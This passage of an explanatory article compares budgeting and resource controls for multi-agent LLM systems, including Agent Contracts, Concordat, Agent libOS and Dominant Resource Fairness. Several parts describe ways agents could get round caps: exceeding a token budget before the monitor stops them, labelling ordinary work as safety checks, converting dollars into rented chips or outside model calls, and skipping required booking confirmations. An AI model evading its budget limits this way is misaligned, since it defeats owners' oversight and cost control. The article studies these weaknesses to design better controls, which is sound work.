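Ye and Tan rule this out with a conservation law. For every resource, the total that all the agents use must not exceed the original budget. To keep to this, a parent may hand out budgets only as long as they add up to no more than its own. Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10 to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens and 20 searches could divide them like this:

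| | Tokens | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 40,000 | 14 |
| Analyst | 30,000 | 2 |
| Writer | 20,000 | 2 |
| Reserve | 10,000 | 2 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20 |

If the analyst asks for another 15,000 tokens at the start, the parent has to refuse, because the reserve holds only 10,000 and spare searches can't make up the shortfall. If the researcher then finishes after using 25,000 tokens and 12 searches, its unused 15,000 tokens and two searches go back to the reserve. The reserve now holds 25,000 tokens and four searches, so the parent can grant the request.

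### Four experiments

Ye and Tan tested the framework with two of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

| Task | Limits under the contract | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems | 50,000 tokens, 3 rounds, 6 model calls | 6 rounds, no token limit | 90% fewer tokens |
| 50 research topics | 100,000 tokens shared by three agents, 6 searches for the researcher | no limits | budgets handed out never exceeded the total |
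| 50 logic puzzles | 30, 60 or 90 seconds, with more reasoning allowed in the longer modes | the three modes with each other | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| 24 crisis communication scenarios | a quality threshold and a limit on rounds | no contract | 23% fewer tokens |

In the programming test, one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions. The average number of tokens fell from 34,606 to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in problems solved was not statistically significant, but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of a few percentage points.

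The 50,000-token cap can't have stopped any of these runs. The variance in token use under the contract was 10.1 million, and a single run that reached 50,000 tokens would have raised it to at least 31 million. The saving must have come from the other limits and from telling the agents about their budgets, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The number of model calls halved, and the average tokens per call fell by 80%, from about 3,850 to 770. The agents without a contract also had to stop after six rounds, so the test didn't reproduce an open-ended loop like the one behind the supposed $47,000 bill.

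In the research test, Ye and Tan report no conservation violations in 50 trials. This result concerns the budgets the parent handed out, and an agent could still exceed its own. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. To guarantee that the total stays within budget, the owner would have to reserve enough tokens before each call, as Khan's library does with dollars.

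The contracts also made the quality of the research reports more consistent. The variance in quality scores was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but only 1.4 times lower when Ye and Tan left out one failed run that had no contract.

Ye and Tan interpret the puzzle results as a trade-off between quality and resources, since the slowest mode used more reasoning and solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than the fastest. However, 26% of runs in the fastest mode hit the time limit, compared with 10% in the slowest. If runs that hit the limit counted as failures, this gap accounts for the whole difference in puzzles solved. The time limit may therefore have mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

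In the crisis communication test, one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything, while the agent with a contract finished the same task.

None of the experiments gave an agent a reason to evade its budget, or its own money and accounts to do it with. They also didn't compare several caps with one well-chosen cap, so they can't show that the additional caps helped.

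### Enforcing the division in software

Khan tested Agent Contracts under a small dollar cap, alongside Khan's own library and a simple Python counter with a lock. All three allowed the first call, refused the second and never overspent. With Agent Contracts, enforcing the cap depends on the programmer running the check before every call. In an earlier comparison, part of the Agent Contracts software failed in every trial, and Khan had to enforce the cap another way.

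In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) check the whole delegation plan before the first model call. Their budgets cover six quantities: rounds, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. They criticise Agent Contracts for enforcing conservation only after agents have used resources. This is partly unfair, because Ye and Tan's software checks each division of the budget when the parent delegates, before the helper starts. But checking the whole plan first can show that it would run out of budget halfway.

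Talluri and colleagues' rule counts the parent's own use as well as its helpers' budgets. In their example, the parent has 30 rounds, 100 calls and 500,000 tokens, and gives its three helpers a total of 30 rounds, 100 calls and 160,000 tokens. This allocation satisfies the rule only if the parent makes no calls of its own. Their proof assumes that every tool has a fixed, known cost. If costs vary, the guarantee holds only on average.

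*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that charges each use of a resource to the agent responsible and to every agent above it. An owner could then let each of three helpers use up to 50,000 tokens from a parent's budget of 100,000, and their combined use would still stop at 100,000. The system reserves the maximum number of tokens before each model call. If it can't tell afterwards how many the call used, it counts the whole reservation as used.

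*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that tracks an agent's tokens, tool calls and dollars, and stops the agent when any limited amount runs out. When an agent passes work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's. Anything limited for the first agent must also be limited for the second. The library doesn't include model prices, so the application has to charge the dollar amounts. If the application doesn't do this, the dollar cap never takes effect.

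Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative amounts. If an agent with 10,000 tokens gave another agent −5,000, the first agent's allowance rose to 15,000. The two allowances still added up to 10,000, so checking the total would not have revealed the error. Version 0.0.3 also kept running agents whose dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4.

Sikaroudi's experiments tested the part of the library that offers an agent only the tools it may use at each stage of a task, not the budgets. Simulated airline customers pressured agents to skip the required confirmation before changing a booking. In 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, a standard agent made at least one change without a clear "yes". The Concordat agent never did, because it didn't have the tools for changing bookings until the customer said yes.

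### Using two limits to check each other

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for separate limits in a different setting: laws that impose duties on AI developers whose projects exceed a certain cost or amount of computing. A developer can keep one of these figures low by letting the other rise. For example, paying people to write training data is expensive but needs no computation, while having a model generate the data is cheap but needs a lot of computing. They therefore recommend a threshold for each, and exceeding either one would trigger the duties.

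Comparing the two figures can also reveal errors or fraud in either one. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computing they took, but it has an invoice that an auditor can check.

Although Casper and colleagues discuss the development of models, both arguments also apply to agents in use. An agent with only a dollar cap could use idle chips that its owner already has, while an agent with only a GPU-hour cap could pay people to do the work. The owner could also check the dollar record against the GPU-hour record. If a cloud company charges $450 for chips at $4.50 per GPU-hour, the agent should have used 100 GPU-hours. If the owner's log shows only 40, the owner would need to account for the other 60.

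Casper and colleagues have six other principles:

- Count everything that goes into the final system, including the training of other models that helped to produce it.
- Leave out the cost of producing open resources that the developer obtains for free.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
- Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't practical.
- Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
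- Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

As an example of ignoring the first principle, they point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 partly learned. Applied to an agent, the principle means counting the work of its helpers and its failed attempts.

The exemption for free resources is less suitable for agents, because it would leave out any free quotas an agent collects. The exemption for reducing risk could be useful. If safety checks and requests for human approval don't count against the main budget, an agent that is running short has no reason to skip them. But the agent could describe ordinary work as a safety check, so the owner should cap checks separately.

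### Comparing agents with different needs

When each resource has its own unit, it can be hard to say which of two agents is using more, since one might hold most of the memory and the other most of the processors. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to compare users of shared computers without pricing each resource. A user's dominant share is the largest share they have of any one resource, and the system gives the next task to the user whose dominant share is smallest.

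The slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* use an example cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, A's dominant share is 4x/18 of the memory and B's is 3y/9 of the processors. These shares are equal when y = 2x/3. The processors run out when x + 3y = 9, which gives x = 3 and y = 2. A then has 12 gigabytes and B has 6 processors, each two thirds of the total.

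Like the utilisation figure in Agent Contracts, the dominant share is the largest of an agent's shares across resources, but it measures use against everything available rather than against the agent's own budget.

Adding up a user's shares can give a worse result. In another example, two users share 70 processors and 70 gigabytes. One needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes per task, and the other needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. Equalising the sum of their shares gives the first user 43% of each resource, less than it would get if they split the cluster in half.

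Ghodsi and colleagues considered prices but saw no clear way to set them. A market could set them, but users could then gain by misstating their needs. In the first example, if A and B each started with half of everything and traded, B would end up with 55% of the processors. B could raise this to 60% by claiming to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1. With dominant resource fairness, users can't gain by overstating their needs.

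Parkes, Procaccia and Shah explain in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that this result assumes users need resources in fixed proportions. Agents may not fit the assumption, because an agent can sometimes replace tokens with processor time by writing a script instead of reading thousands of records. The method also only divides the available resources, so an agent working alone could take all of them, and the owner would still need caps.

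An agent could also get a larger share of resources by creating helpers if the system treated each helper as a separate user. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each top-level agent an equal share of the available servers and dividing that share among its active helpers.

Lee and colleagues compare agents by how much sharing a server slows them down. They divide the time an agent spends waiting for and using the model by the time it would need if it had the server to itself. Time works as a common measure because a shortage of memory, arithmetic or bandwidth slows the agent. If four agents share a server equally, each should take four times as long as it would alone. An agent that takes eight times as long is getting half its fair share. In tests, a scheduler that gave priority to agents that had fallen behind reduced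 this unfairness for the worst-affected agents by an average of 44%. Its output was between 92% and 127% of that of existing systems. Slowdown shows whether an agent is getting its share of a busy server, but it doesn't limit the agent's total use.

### Difficulties with separate caps

One objection to separate caps is that each additional cap is another number the owner can get wrong. Suppose an owner sets six caps, each of which would stop 2% of legitimate jobs. If they all stop the same jobs, the total is 2%, but if they all stop different ones, it is 12%. To be sure of stopping no more than 2% in total, the owner would have to set each cap to stop only about one legitimate job in 300. An owner with records of only 100 jobs can't reliably estimate where to set such a cap. It is probably better to cap only the quantities that could cause real harm and record the others without a limit.

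The tightest cap can also stop useful work while the other budgets are almost unspent, as the time limit may have done in the puzzle test. Dividing budgets among helper agents makes this more likely. When Khan split 60 units equally among three agents, each got 20 and none could start. When they shared the 60 units through a lock, one could run. With 100 units split equally, all three ran and spent only 69 in total.

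A shared budget wastes less, but agents can use it unevenly. In another of Khan's trials, four agents shared five cents on a first-come, first-served basis and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. The owner could combine the two methods by giving each agent a small guaranteed budget and keeping the rest in a shared reserve. An agent that reached a cap could also pause and ask for more instead of losing its work.

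A more serious problem is that separate caps don't prevent an agent from converting one resource into another. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a cloud provider that set separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" slots, which were meant for two stages of large-scale data processing. Some users noticed that the map quota was low and ran their map work in the reduce slots. They stayed within both quotas but did more map work than the provider had intended.

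Similarly, the reach formula showed that an agent with $50 and 10 GPU-hours could use 30 GPU-hours by renting more chips. If the owner counted rented hours against the GPU-hour cap, the agent would have to stop after 10 GPU-hours. But it could still spend the $50 on answers from an outside model, which are computed on someone else's chips and don't appear in the owner's GPU-hour record.

The contract's list of permitted tools can block some of these exchanges. In Ye and Tan's example, an agent with a contract for data analysis can't use payment services, even if it has the technical means to reach them. The list is much less effective if a permitted tool runs arbitrary code with internet access, because the code could contact a payment service directly.
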